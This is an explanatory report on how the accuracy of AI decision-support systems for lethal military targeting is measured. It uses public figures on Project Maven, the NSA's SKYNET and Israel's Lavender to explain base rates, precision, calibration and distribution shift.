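# Whose evaluation counts: measuring the performance of AI decision-support in lethal targeting

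## What is measured when an AI system recommends targets

A targeting decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. The idea is old, but these systems have recently drawn attention for adding machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza, Russia and Ukraine have both reportedly used them in their war, and the United States used one in its 2026 war with Iran.

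Officials, manufacturers, journalists and critics all quote figures for how well these systems work, but the figures often measure different things. One may be the share of tanks that a program found in a set of photographs, another the number of targets that a headquarters struck in a month. To compare them, a reader needs to know how a military staff processes targets and which stage of that process each figure measures.

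### Decision support and autonomous weapons

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort the work of decision-support systems into describing, predicting and recommending. A program may filter intelligence and flag what matters, forecast where enemy troops will move, or propose a target. Products perform some or all of these tasks.

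Once a person has switched it on, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human input. It does this by matching its sensor readings against a target profile, a description that people wrote in advance. The weapon need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

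If the software mistakes a farmer's truck for a rocket launcher, an autonomous weapon will attack the truck unless something stops it. With decision support, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, the error causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Testing the software alone therefore leaves more unmeasured for decision support than for an autonomous weapon, because the outcome also depends on what the person does with the recommendation.

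The border between the two is not firm. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target by itself, so its category depends on which mode is set. If an operator in manual mode approves every recommendation without examining it, the system works almost as it would in auto-fire mode.

### The Maven Smart System

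The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform from the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. People now use "Maven" to mean several things. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes the wider Maven programme, which includes models that recognise objects in images, from the Smart System, the platform that displays those models' output alongside much else.

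The user sees a map. Computer-vision models label possible targets in live satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around each one. A person can confirm or reject the label. The user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in the same interface. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Language models let analysts ask questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude originally provided this capability, but the company and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over limits on its use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that a full replacement was close.

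A performance figure for "Maven" may describe a vision model, the platform, or a whole headquarters. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of an Iraq War cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. This finding concerns the number of staff needed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a claim by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or about 340 a day. That figure measures throughput, the number of targets handled in a given period, and would be the same if a tenth of the targets had turned out to be civilian.

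### One truck, from detection to assessment

The example here is a hypothetical truck parked behind a warehouse in an enemy-held town. It follows the American procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Other militaries divide the work differently, and in practice staffs run several steps at once or repeat them.

A drone films a warehouse, and a vision model draws a box around a truck, with a label and perhaps a score for how likely the label is to be right. This step, called detection, establishes only that an object of a certain type is probably there.

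The next step is identification, in which an analyst has to work out what the truck is doing and for whom. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary from a British defence think tank, recommends that analysts check the machine's answer against another kind of intelligence, such as phone signals or a human source, unless the machine's certainty is near 100 percent ("and hopefully even then"). Identifying a person is harder still, because membership of an army isn't visible on camera as a truck is, and both the software and the analyst have to infer it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the casualty-monitoring group made with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional man named Christo. Software scores his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, which is the cut-off, based on his social media posts, his phone calls and the places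 where cameras saw him. The analyst has three minutes, skips part of the evidence and confirms the score.

If the truck still looks like a target, staff nominate it. A target nomination is a proposal, not yet approved, to attack a person, object or place. American staffs nominate twice, first to open a file on the truck as a possible target and again, after checks, to propose attacking it in a particular period. Anyone who reports a number of "nominations" should say which kind they counted.

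The checks in between vary in strength. Intelligence agencies may vet the truck if the commander thinks the staff could have misjudged what it is, but this is optional, and their doubts do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it would overwhelm the agencies. Validation is a firmer check, in which a board or similar body confirms that the truck fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own orders on when its forces may fire. Staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies and similar sites. Then they match a weapon to the target and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and civilian property that they expect from the strike. That estimate assumes that the truck is military, so if it really belongs to a baker, the estimate does not count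 the baker driving it.

The force commander approves a ranked list of targets, with advice from a military lawyer. If expected civilian harm exceeds a set level, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs rule out deciding such cases "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

Before firing, the attacking unit has to identify the truck again, well enough to support the decision to engage. All this can take days for a planned target. For a truck that turns up unexpectedly and may drive off, staff use dynamic targeting, which compresses the same steps, and they may know less about the target when they strike. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, note that most of the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen resulted from dynamic targeting. So did the American strike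 on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, although the hospital was on the no-strike list.

After a strike, the military estimates what it hit and destroyed, a process called battle damage assessment. Analysts judge the physical damage first, then whether the target can still do its job, then the effect on the larger system it served. They grade their confidence as confirmed, probable or possible, and they also report collateral damage. An analyst can do all of this well without reconsidering whether the target was military.

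### Five places to define success

Any score needs a ground truth, the answer that the scorers treat as correct. For the truck, there are at least five moments when someone could compare what happened with a ground truth, and different people usually make these comparisons.

| Point of measurement | What counts as success | Who usually measures it | Usual ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The object is what the label says | Developer or official tester | Labels that people gave to images |
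| Nomination | The proposed target is a genuine one | Operating unit | Analysts' judgement, sometimes later intelligence |
| Joint decision | Person and machine together accept good recommendations and reject bad ones | Researchers, in experiments | Answers known to the experimenters |
| Strike | The weapon hits what the crew aimed at | Operating unit | Video, imagery, crew reports |
| Civilian harm | The attack spares civilians | Military investigators, outside casualty recorders | Witnesses, footage, hospital and death records |

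Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. If the vision model labels a baker's truck "truck", the developer records a correct detection. If the bomb lands on the truck, the unit records a hit. The case appears as a failure only when target nominations are assessed and civilian deaths are counted.

Weapons makers and spokespeople blur this when they talk about precision. RUSI's commentary spells out that a munition's precision is its likelihood of hitting the intended target, whereas a discriminate strike hits only that target. The GBU-31, a guided bomb of about 900 kilograms, is precise, and its lethal radius runs to hundreds of metres. (In statistics "precision" means something else again, as the next example will show.)

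Detection is the easiest thing to score because anyone can check the photograph again, and the accuracy figures in circulation for Maven's vision models measure detection. Target nominations are harder to score because the unit that proposes a target usually holds the only intelligence about it, so it evaluates its own work. When the target is a person, the "correct" answer may be just another analyst's estimate. This problem affects every accuracy figure for Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants.

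Researchers who study the joint decision of a person and a machine know the right answers. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, reviewed over 100 papers on people making decisions with a machine's help. Participants in these studies predicted reoffending, diagnosed illnesses, approved loans and picked films, and one listed task was military planning with unmanned vehicles. Such experiments can reveal automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It is unclear how far the findings apply to a command post, and Lai and colleagues caution that results from artificial tasks may not generalise to real ones.

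Investigators of civilian harm start instead with the people killed. Devitt and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties involving militaries that had put every strike through legal and policy review. In some cases, commanders had knowingly accepted harm to civilians. The vast majority of incidents came from human error, in which people missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants, and the targets were valid on paper until someone checked afterwards.

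Devitt and colleagues take this finding as a reason to hope that AI could catch some of the mistakes people make, and they may be right. The finding also means that a machine's error rate is hard to interpret without the error rate of unaided people on the same task, and militaries seldom publish either.

### Accuracy, precision and the base rate

In an invented example, a detector examines 1,000 vehicles in a district, of which 20 are military and 980 are civilian. The base rate, the share of true targets among everything the system examines, is 2 percent. The detector finds 90 percent of the military vehicles (its recall) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilian ones (its false positive rate).

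| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Civilian | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Here the detector correctly classifies 18 military and 931 civilian vehicles, so its accuracy is 949 out of 1,000, or 94.9 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly, which here is 18 out of 67, or 27 percent. The other 73 percent of flagged vehicles are civilian.

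A manufacturer could advertise 94.9 percent accuracy, an official could cite a 5 percent false positive rate, and a critic could object that nearly three in four flags are wrong, and all three would be correctly describing the same results. Accuracy is the least useful of these measures here, because civilian vehicles are so common that a detector that never flagged anything would score 98 percent.

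The trouble comes from the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the same detector scans 1,000 vehicles of which 500 are military, say in a test set or an armoured column, it flags 450 military and 25 civilian ones. Its precision rises to 95 percent and its accuracy falls slightly, to 92.5 percent, although the software has not changed. Precision measured in a test with many tanks is therefore a poor guide to precision in a town with few. To reach 90 percent precision in the original district at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only 2 of the 980 civilian vehicles, a false positive rate of about 0.2 percent.

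Whoever runs the system can also change the threshold, the level of certainty at which it flags a vehicle. Suppose a stricter setting finds only 12 of the 20 military vehicles but wrongly flags just 5 civilian ones. Precision rises to 71 percent, but the system misses eight targets instead of two. Which setting is better depends on how much worse it is to attack a civilian truck than to miss a military one. Engineers cannot determine that from the data, and published scores often omit the threshold used.

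The share of military vehicles among approved targets also depends on the person reviewing the detector's flags. One reviewer goes through the original detector's 67 flags, keeps all 18 military vehicles and rejects 44 of the 49 civilian ones, so 78 percent of the remaining 23 are military. Another reviewer approves every flag, which leaves the figure at 27 percent. The detector's own score is the same in both cases. Neither reviewer finds the two military vehicles that the detector missed, because they see only the vehicles it flagged.

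### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law does not specify which of these numbers matters or how high it must be. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects and to direct attacks only at military targets, though civilians lose their protection from attack when they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to civilians. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt, and a similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The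 United States never ratified the protocol, but in 2023 the Pentagon added a presumption of civilian status to its own Law of War Manual.

None of these is an accuracy threshold, partly because they bind people. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that the duty to comply with the law falls on the humans who use a system, never on the system. Those humans must judge a particular attack using the information they have at the time. An accuracy score is an average over many cases, most of which are irrelevant to that attack.

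The duties also cover things the score leaves out. An attack on a correctly identified rocket launcher can be unlawful if it would kill a hundred people next door. Attacking the baker's truck may be a lawful mistake if the commander had good reason to think it was military and took all feasible precautions. Armed forces do sometimes use fixed numbers, such as the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" that RUSI's commentary says the United States used in Iraq and Afghanistan. But that number concerned the civilian deaths expected from a strike, not how often the target was wrong.

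Test scores are still relevant evidence for the legal judgement. A commander who knows that 73 percent of a detector's flags are on civilian vehicles can hardly treat a flag as sufficient reason to attack, and has every reason to order another look. The same commander may not see the need for one if told only that the detector is 94.9 percent accurate.

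## Accuracy tests on images: Project Maven

The public accuracy figures for Maven go back to December 2017, when its first vision models went into the field, and the people who quote them rarely explain how they were measured. A percentage can be hard to interpret without that explanation, because the score depends on choices someone makes before the test begins.

### How engineers score a detector

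People first draw a box around each object of interest in a set of images and give it a label such as "truck" or "tank". These boxes are the ground truth. The model then gets the same images without the boxes and draws its own, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A scoring program matches the model's boxes to the human-drawn ones. An unmatched model box counts as a false alarm, and an unmatched human box counts as a missed object.

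Two boxes almost never coincide exactly, so the scorers need a rule for how close is close enough. They usually divide the area where the boxes overlap by the total area the boxes cover. This ratio is called intersection over union, and a common pass mark is 0.5, which is stricter than it sounds for small objects. Suppose a truck fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and the model draws a box of the same size, but two pixels too far right and two pixels too low. The overlap is 8 × 8 = 64 pixels, the combined area is 200 − 64 = 136, and the ratio is 0.47. The scorers count a miss and a false alarm, even though anyone looking at the screen would have found the truck.

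The scorers also choose a confidence threshold and ignore every box below it, which creates the trade-off between misses and false alarms described earlier. *Scoring Detectors and Trackers*, the manual for VIAME's scoring program, explains that such software can calculate precision and recall at many thresholds in one run. A single published percentage gives the result at only one of those thresholds.

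Accuracy, meaning right answers divided by all answers, can't really be calculated for this task. The detector in the earlier example sorted a fixed list of 1,000 vehicles, but a photograph of open country has no list of the things in it that aren't tanks, so nobody can count how many of them the model correctly left unmarked. When an official calls a detector "80 percent accurate", the number could be its recall, its precision, or the share of its boxes with the right label. These figures can differ widely, as recall and precision did in the earlier example.

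### Who writes the labels and picks the images

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of the book *Project Maven* (2026), told The Wire China that the project first relied on volunteers from the armed services to label its images. Their work was inconsistent, and some got so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the images. The project then used commercial firms, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, now has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone.

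Bad labels distort a model's test score as well as its training. If a labeller overlooks a camouflaged launcher that the model finds, the test counts the detection as a false alarm. If both overlook it, the test does not record the miss.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, reports that the project hired a contractor, the MORSE Corporation, to test the models continuously while other companies built them. In a presentation about its testing toolkit, MORSE lists one tool for "optimal splitting", presumably of images into training and test sets, and another for AI-assisted labels. It isn't clear whether Maven's tests used either tool, but splitting and labelling both affect the result. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a model trained on some of them will do well on the rest.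 And when software proposes labels for people to accept, the test labels may contain the same mistakes the model makes.

Whoever picks the images also decides how hard the test is. In the first of the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, in late 2020, the algorithm had to find an inflatable tank standing in the open on an army base in North Carolina, C4ISRNET reported. That was a reasonable first step for checking that data could get from a satellite image to a missile unit, but it gave very little evidence of whether the algorithm could find a real tank under trees.

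### The 2017 drone trial

The oldest figures appear in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), which other outlets credit to Defense One. The software was helping analysts with video from a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. A few days into the trial, it correctly identified objects such as people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. Just over a week in, the figure was about 80 percent.

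The team updated the software six times in about eight days, and analysts corrected its mistakes. Part of the improvement therefore came from fitting the model to one place, so the 80 percent figure is a weak guide to how it would have performed elsewhere. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, acknowledged this. The team had trained the models on archived drone video from other areas, and a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. Nobody quoted in the story explained how many objects the team had counted, who had judged the answers, or whether 80 percent was the share of objects found or the share of boxes that were correct.

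Press coverage soon dropped some of the number's context. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated the 80 percent figure without the earlier 60 percent figure. International Business Times UK reported it as "80% accuracy in identifying targets", which is a much larger claim because most people and cars in a drone video are not targets.

Manson gives a less flattering account of the first deployment, in Somalia. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it, Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of her book. Manson explains one reason in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The model assessed every video frame separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and it was "picking up everything". It also labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to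 *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book. The operators later returned to it with help from a contractor, and during a live raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, Kraus reports.

This may or may not be the trial behind the 80 percent figure. If it is, both accounts can be true, because a detector can find 80 percent of the objects even if most of the boxes it draws are wrong.

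### Sixty percent against 84

The comparison with human analysts comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Maven successfully identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. The summary omits who ran the tests, which objects they covered and how many images they used, and the underlying test report does not appear to be public.

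Without that report, outsiders can't tell whether the people and the software saw the same images, how long the people had, or how many false alarms each raised. The margin of error also depends on the number of images. For a score of 60 percent, it is about 14 points either way with 50 images and about 3 points with 1,000.

The human figure is in some ways the more valuable one. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. If 84 percent is right, trained analysts fail on about one object in six. The answer key may also contain human errors, depending on the images used. If the testers used the Army's own vehicles, parked in known positions, they knew the correct answers independently. If they used pictures of enemy equipment, other analysts probably supplied the answers, and presumably made mistakes too.

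*Point, click, destroy* describes how an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. The result matters because a delay like that could kill someone. But it comes from a single clip, which the team tested because a person had been slow on it. A fair comparison would also include clips on which the software was slow.

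### New terrain and new weather

When the images a model processes in use differ systematically from those it was trained on, its test score no longer predicts its performance well. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. It happened several times in Project Maven. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson put the Philippine figure at "30 percent accuracy or lower".

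The models struggled even more in Ukraine, where, Manson told The Wire China, they could not recognise objects in snow and detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent. They also could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, which made them useless for battle damage assessment. The Americans redirected satellites, collected pictures of the Russian columns and had the vendors retrain their models. The scores began to recover, but this took time that an army that has just been invaded may not have.

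Retraining also needs labelled images, and a single algorithm may require 10,000 of them. The project had plenty of desert video because American drones had spent years over deserts. It had very little video of submarines at first because the Navy wiped its patrol planes' hard drives after every mission. Manson says that on a boat with only one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

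Soldiers sometimes notice the shift. Probasco describes how changing weather degraded an algorithm, and soldiers worked with the developers to improve it. The corps ran 90-day cycles of development and testing, which made such repairs easier. In other cases, operators switched an algorithm off when they saw its accuracy fall. This safeguard is sensible, but it works only if someone notices the errors, and misses are harder to notice than false alarms.

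### Ninety percent confident and 25 percent right

The clearest public example of a related problem is a US Air Force experiment outside the published Maven record. In a December 2021 Defense One story, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson described a target-recognition program that had worked well when looking for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. The testers then had it look for several missiles in data from a different sensor, almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time.

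The 25 percent result is a case of distribution shift. Defense One's reporter called the change "a subtle tweak", but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear from the story which of them lowered the accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data.

The 90 percent is a failure of calibration. A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that for every score *p*,

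P(correct | score = *p*) = *p*.

Of 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, about 90 should be correct. If the individual scores from Simpson's program were close to the average he gave, about 25 would have been correct. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would then have removed almost none of the false alarms. Engineers can correct overconfidence by comparing scores with labelled images and rescaling the scores, but the correction works only for similar images. In a new place they first need new labels, which an army tends to lack at the start of a war.

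Poor calibration may be worse for analysts than low accuracy. They can still use a program that is right only a quarter of the time if its confidence scores are correspondingly low, because they can see that its results need checking. But any rule that lets them skip a second check when the model is nearly certain depends on high scores being reliable. If the model is badly calibrated, analysts may skip the cases that most need checking.

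The description of these figures has also changed in retelling. In 2026 Air Force Times carried a story in which the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test of an experimental program, using round numbers in a talk. His figures show that a large gap between confidence and accuracy can occur, but not how common it is in systems that armed forces use.

### What has come out since 2024

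Officials have since published figures on speed. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the director of NGA, said that the time between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80 percent (Defense One, 2025). This figure is unrelated to the 80 percent from 2017. Whitworth also described an exercise in which one targeting cell cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025).

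The available sources describe Maven's accuracy only in general terms and give no percentages. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for Maven, and CSIS writes that the Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. GovCIO Media & Research's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* reports that Whitworth also said NGA now has many models because it can tailor them to different situations. A single accuracy figure for "Maven" would therefore mean little today, even if NGA released one.

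Manson's book adds a more useful figure. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. A rate per area avoids the problem with accuracy described above and gives a sense of the work involved, since a search of 100 square kilometres would yield about 1,000 false boxes. It doesn't give the precision, which also depends on how many real objects were there.

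The 60 percent figure from 2024 is old by the standards of computer vision, and NGA has had time and money to improve on it. The current models may well be much better, so the figure is poor evidence against the system in use today. Their performance is not public, however, so outsiders have to take any improvement on trust.

### The analyst and the software together

According to Manson, Maven's developers said that the unfavourable comparison with people did not compare "apples with apples". The software could search territory that no human staff could cover, and people would then check what it found, so a fair test would assess the software and the people together.

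CSIS cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. An analyst's 84 percent score applies only to the images the analyst looks at. Suppose a batch of images contains 1,000 tanks and the staff have time to review a random 5 percent of it. Without software, they look at images of about 50 tanks and recognise 42. If software scans the whole batch and finds 60 percent of the tanks, it marks 600, and analysts who recognise 84 percent of those will confirm about 500. The staff then find about twelve times as many tanks, even though the software is much worse than a person at recognising them. Shanahan saw the demand for such software, and Breaking Defense quotes him on special operators who pushed hard for tools they knew to be imperfect.

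The calculation also has to include false alarms. If the same batch covers 10,000 square kilometres and the software draws ten wrong boxes in each, the analysts have to find those 600 tanks among 100,600 boxes. If they wrongly accept 1 percent of the false ones, they approve 1,000 things that are not tanks, about twice the number of real tanks they confirm. These figures come from different tests and may not be comparable, and a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more tanks. Still, the example shows how much the argument depends on how well the analysts check the boxes.

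The gain also depends on what the analysts would otherwise be doing. If they have time to search an image properly, the software can make them less accurate. An analyst who looks only inside the yellow boxes can find at most the 60 percent the software found, compared with 84 percent without it. An analyst who searches the whole image and uses the boxes as a second opinion should do at least as well as before, as with the man in the bushes, provided the false alarms are not too distracting.

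Small display choices also affect an analyst's chance of judging a person correctly, even though they don't change the detector's score. Manson told Hendrix that the team in Somalia had to decide whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, because a blob could cover whatever the person was carrying on their shoulder, which might be a weapon.

The developers are right that the detector and its human operator should be tested together, and the pair could score better or worse than the detector alone. The little public evidence on how well operators check detections is mixed. Some operators noticed that algorithms were failing and switched them off. One officer, quoted by Kraus, described agreeing with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This might mean that the detections were obviously right or that nobody was really looking.

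The 18th Airborne Corps measured people and software together to some extent. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, its commander at the time, held the developers accountable for the efficiency of targeting rather than for technical milestones. Assessing how well analysts checked the software's detections would also require counting the wrong detections they approved and the real objects they missed. No such count for Maven appears to be public.

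## Accuracy checks on people: SKYNET and Lavender

Testers can photograph a tank to check whether a program recognises it, but they can't confirm by sight that someone belongs to an armed group. A Hamas fighter at home looks like any other man, and he is a fighter because of his role in an organisation that hides its membership. The ground truth has to come from intelligence, such as intercepted calls and informants, and from an analyst's judgement of what it shows. In the two best-documented cases, the American program SKYNET and the Israeli system Lavender, the organisation that ran the system also supplied that judgement.

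Checking the system's accuracy also requires a definition of a target. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (Israel Defense Forces, 2024) defines lawful human targets as members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who take a direct part in hostilities. But Hamas also ran a government in Gaza, and a police officer or rescue worker may phone the same people as a fighter does. Someone has to decide whether such a person is a lawful target before anyone can check whether a program classified them correctly.

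### Seven phones in Pakistan

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program for finding militants through phone records. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) published the agency's June 2012 slides about the program, which Edward Snowden had leaked. The analysts started with a few phones that they believed belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and looked for other people who used phones in similar ways. They derived 80 features of behaviour from metadata, which covers when, where and with whom a phone connects, but not what anyone says. The couriers' phones, for example, connected to more cell sites than typical Pakistani phones, because couriers travelled more.

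The analysts scanned about 55 million "selectors", meaning identifiers such as phone numbers. These were all the selectors the agency had seen in Pakistan and had not seen leave Pakistan or Afghanistan. One person can have several selectors, so the number of people was probably lower.

The test had only seven known positives, each a pair of phone number and SIM card. In each round the analysts set one pair aside, trained the program to tell the other six from randomly chosen selectors, and checked how highly it scored the pair it had not seen. They assumed that the random selectors were not targets, which is nearly true if couriers are rare. The slides give these results:

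| Method | False alarm rate when the program misses half the couriers | Selectors in the top 500 that the NSA was already monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 (expected) |
| Similarity to the average known courier | 20% | not given |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest with extra training data | 0.008% | 21 |

The false alarm rate here is the false positive rate. At 0.18 percent, the program would wrongly flag 99,000 out of 55 million, and at the lower rate of 0.008 percent, it would wrongly flag 4,400. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) reported the higher figure as nearly 99,000 mislabelled people, although the slides count selectors.

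The slides don't include an estimate of the number of couriers. If 1,000 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers, which is probably generous, the program would miss half of them and find 500. It would flag 99,500 selectors in total, so its precision would be about 0.5 percent. With the extra training data, precision would rise to 500 out of 4,900, or about 10 percent. Even the first result would save an analyst a great deal of searching, since a random selector would have a 1 in 55,000 chance of belonging to a courier, but using either result as a list of people to attack would be indefensible.

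### What the SKYNET test could establish

Both error rates depend on very few cases. If the program found four of the seven couriers' phones, its true recall could be from about 18 to 90 percent. The analysts measured false alarms on 100,000 selectors, so a rate of 0.008 percent means eight false alarms. Each additional false alarm in the test would have meant 550 more across the country.

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. He objected that the agency had very few known terrorists to train and test the model on, and that its results would be unsound if it had used the same records for both. The slides show that the analysts held out each pair in turn when testing on the couriers, which partly meets his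 objection. For everyone else, the slides mention 100,000 random selectors in training and 100,000 in testing, but do not make clear whether these were different ones. If they were the same, the false alarm rate is too low, because a random forest can largely memorise its training examples.

Measured accuracy also depends on the comparison group. An early version of the program had an error rate of 10 to 20 percent at the threshold where misses and false alarms were equally common. It did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with selectors that had been in Pakistan and stayed in the region. The first comparison was presumably easier, like testing a tank detector on a tank in the open.

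The analysts chose the extra training data partly for the behaviour they wanted the program to detect. They searched NSA reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. Some of the owners may never have been couriers.

The analysts were encouraged that the NSA was already monitoring 21 of SKYNET's top 500 selectors, since chance would have produced fewer than one. This is decent evidence that SKYNET could find phones of interest to the NSA. But the NSA monitors a phone because someone there suspects its user, so the check measured only whether SKYNET's results matched the agency's existing suspicions. It also didn't establish whether the users of the other 479 selectors were undiscovered couriers or uninvolved people.

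On one slide, the highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist at Al Jazeera. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, but SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that he "absolutely" denied being a member. Whether the program identified him correctly therefore depends on whether it is judged by the NSA's records or by his own account. A reporter who covers militants may well travel and make calls much as their couriers do, and nothing in the test could distinguish the two.

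### Whether SKYNET selected people for attack

The harshest accounts linked these errors to drone strikes. *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, a 2016 article by Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup, quoted a former director of both the CIA and the NSA as saying "we kill people based on metadata". That remark shows that metadata contributed to killings, but not that SKYNET's scores did.

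No public evidence shows that a SKYNET score directly triggered a strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that the program selected targets alone, and more likely that it was one of several sources for analysts and commanders. A second set of slides, which The Intercept also published, supports this. It lists the courier models beside simpler signs, such as frequent SIM swapping and phones that only receive calls, and includes a stage called "analytic triage". The United States also can't have attacked the user of every selector flagged at a threshold that produces 99,000 false alarms, because Privacy International puts the total killed by drone strikes since 2004 at 2,500 to 4,000.

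This reply weakens the claim that the program killed thousands, but the error rate still matters. Just Security points out that uncertainty in one source carries over into the decisions people base on it, to a degree that depends on how much weight they give that source. Just Security also raises a legal objection that better statistics would not remove. Belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Direct participation in hostilities depends on what people do, and metadata mostly reveals whom they associate with.

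### How Lavender scored people

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, made the Lavender system public. Its sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system learned the characteristics of known operatives, looked for them in the rest of the population, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

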